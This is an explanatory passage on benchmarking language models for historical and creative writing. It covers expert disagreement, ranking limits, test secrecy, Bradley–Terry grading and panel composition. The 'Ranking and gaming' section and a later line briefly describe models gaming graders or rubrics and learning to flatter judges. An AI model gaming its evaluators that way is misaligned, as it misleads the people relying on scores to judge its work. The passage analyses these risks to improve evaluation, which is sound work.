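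Sorting tasks have an answer key, but scholars don't always treat it as final. Bamman and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a program to recognise haiku. A benchmark would just count the poems the program got wrong as errors, but the researchers studied them to question where the boundary of the form lies.

### Ranking and gaming

If experts disagree about the answers, a test may not be able to show which model is better. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which covers training and testing models on creative writing, acknowledges that the true order of quality "is not always well-defined". In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), an example from Korea, all three readers gave essays by each of four models higher average marks than students' essays, but two readers put the model Qwen2 first and the third preferred GPT-4o. The readers agreed on the large differences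 but not on the small ones. Coding tests have the same limitation, since Huang found most pairs of leading software agents too close to rank.

Gaming is a more serious problem. A developer who trained a model to score well with Tutone's grader would get more of the prose that the grader already overrates. Rubrics written by people carry a different risk. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites the argument that a rubric sets the criteria in advance, while good creative work can be valuable in ways its judges did not foresee. A model that writes to the rubric may therefore score well even as its writing becomes duller.

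Test questions are harder to keep secret in history than in mathematics, because nobody can write new nineteenth-century texts. Underwood and colleagues say it is now too late to create a truly hidden test set. They chose obscure books and published only a sample of their questions. They also asked four models to fill in rare names from 16 of the books, and all 240 attempts failed, which suggests that the models had not memorised the books.

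Follow-up questions from a person are harder to prepare for than a fixed list, though a model could still learn to flatter its judges. Training a model to please demanding readers may also improve its writing. In Chakrabarty's study, training on an author's works made the model's prose less clichéd, which appears to be partly why trained readers came to prefer it.

### Scoring without a single key

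Testers can report the spread of expert judgements instead of reducing them to one number. Suppose ten historians mark two summaries out of 5. All ten give summary A a 3, while five give summary B a 5 and five give it a 1. Both average 3, but a teacher might put A in a handout and use B to start a debate in class. Once the historians have done the marking, publishing each mark with the marker's specialism takes almost no extra work.

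Underwood and colleagues go further and measure how much acceptable answers differ from one another. For their harder questions, a model grader compares a new answer with genuine historical passages and with decoys that are wrong or out of period, two at a time. The Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to chess ratings, then assigns each text a strength, so that the grader should prefer a text of strength *a* to one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If a genuine passage has strength 4 and a decoy has strength 1, the grader should prefer the genuine passage 80% of the time. If the new answer has strength 2, the grader should prefer it to the decoy two-thirds of the time and prefer the genuine passage to it two-thirds of the time.

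To decide whether 2 is good enough, the team uses 80 questions that each have several genuine answers, such as statements by different liberal politicians in the 1840s. They take out one genuine answer, score it as if a model had written it, and set the scale so that such answers average 0.90. A model can then score high without matching any particular passage, if its answer holds up about as well as another genuine one.

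None of the models tested was fully convincing as a voice from the past. Reasoning models could usually identify their own weak answers when these were options in a multiple-choice question, so a multiple-choice test would have overestimated how well they write.

Automatic graders can preserve disagreement too. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats differences between experts as a normal part of creative evaluation, and compares graders based on the experts' combined judgement with graders that each follow one expert. Asking several different models is unlikely to work as well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that where human raters relied on conventions missing from the written rubric, the language models all fell short in the same direction, so their agreement could hide a shared mistake.

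The spread also depends on who is on the panel. Ten historians from one department could agree closely and still leave out a view that is common elsewhere. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) tests models on contested events, but no professional historians helped build the test. Its authors say the reference accounts reflect their own perspectives, and they published the accounts so that others can challenge them.

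For some purposes, a score is unnecessary. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a tool for reading two models' outputs side by side and annotating them, as a literary scholar would compare two versions of a poem. A publisher choosing a model to draft translations might learn more from an afternoon of comparing outputs this way than from a ranking.

A test that needs scores can record disagreement without having every expert mark every answer. Foster and colleagues had six assessors but only one human score for each of 4,012 answers, so their results can't show where the assessors would have differed. If all six had marked the same 300 answers and divided up the rest, this would have added 1,500 marks, or about 37%.
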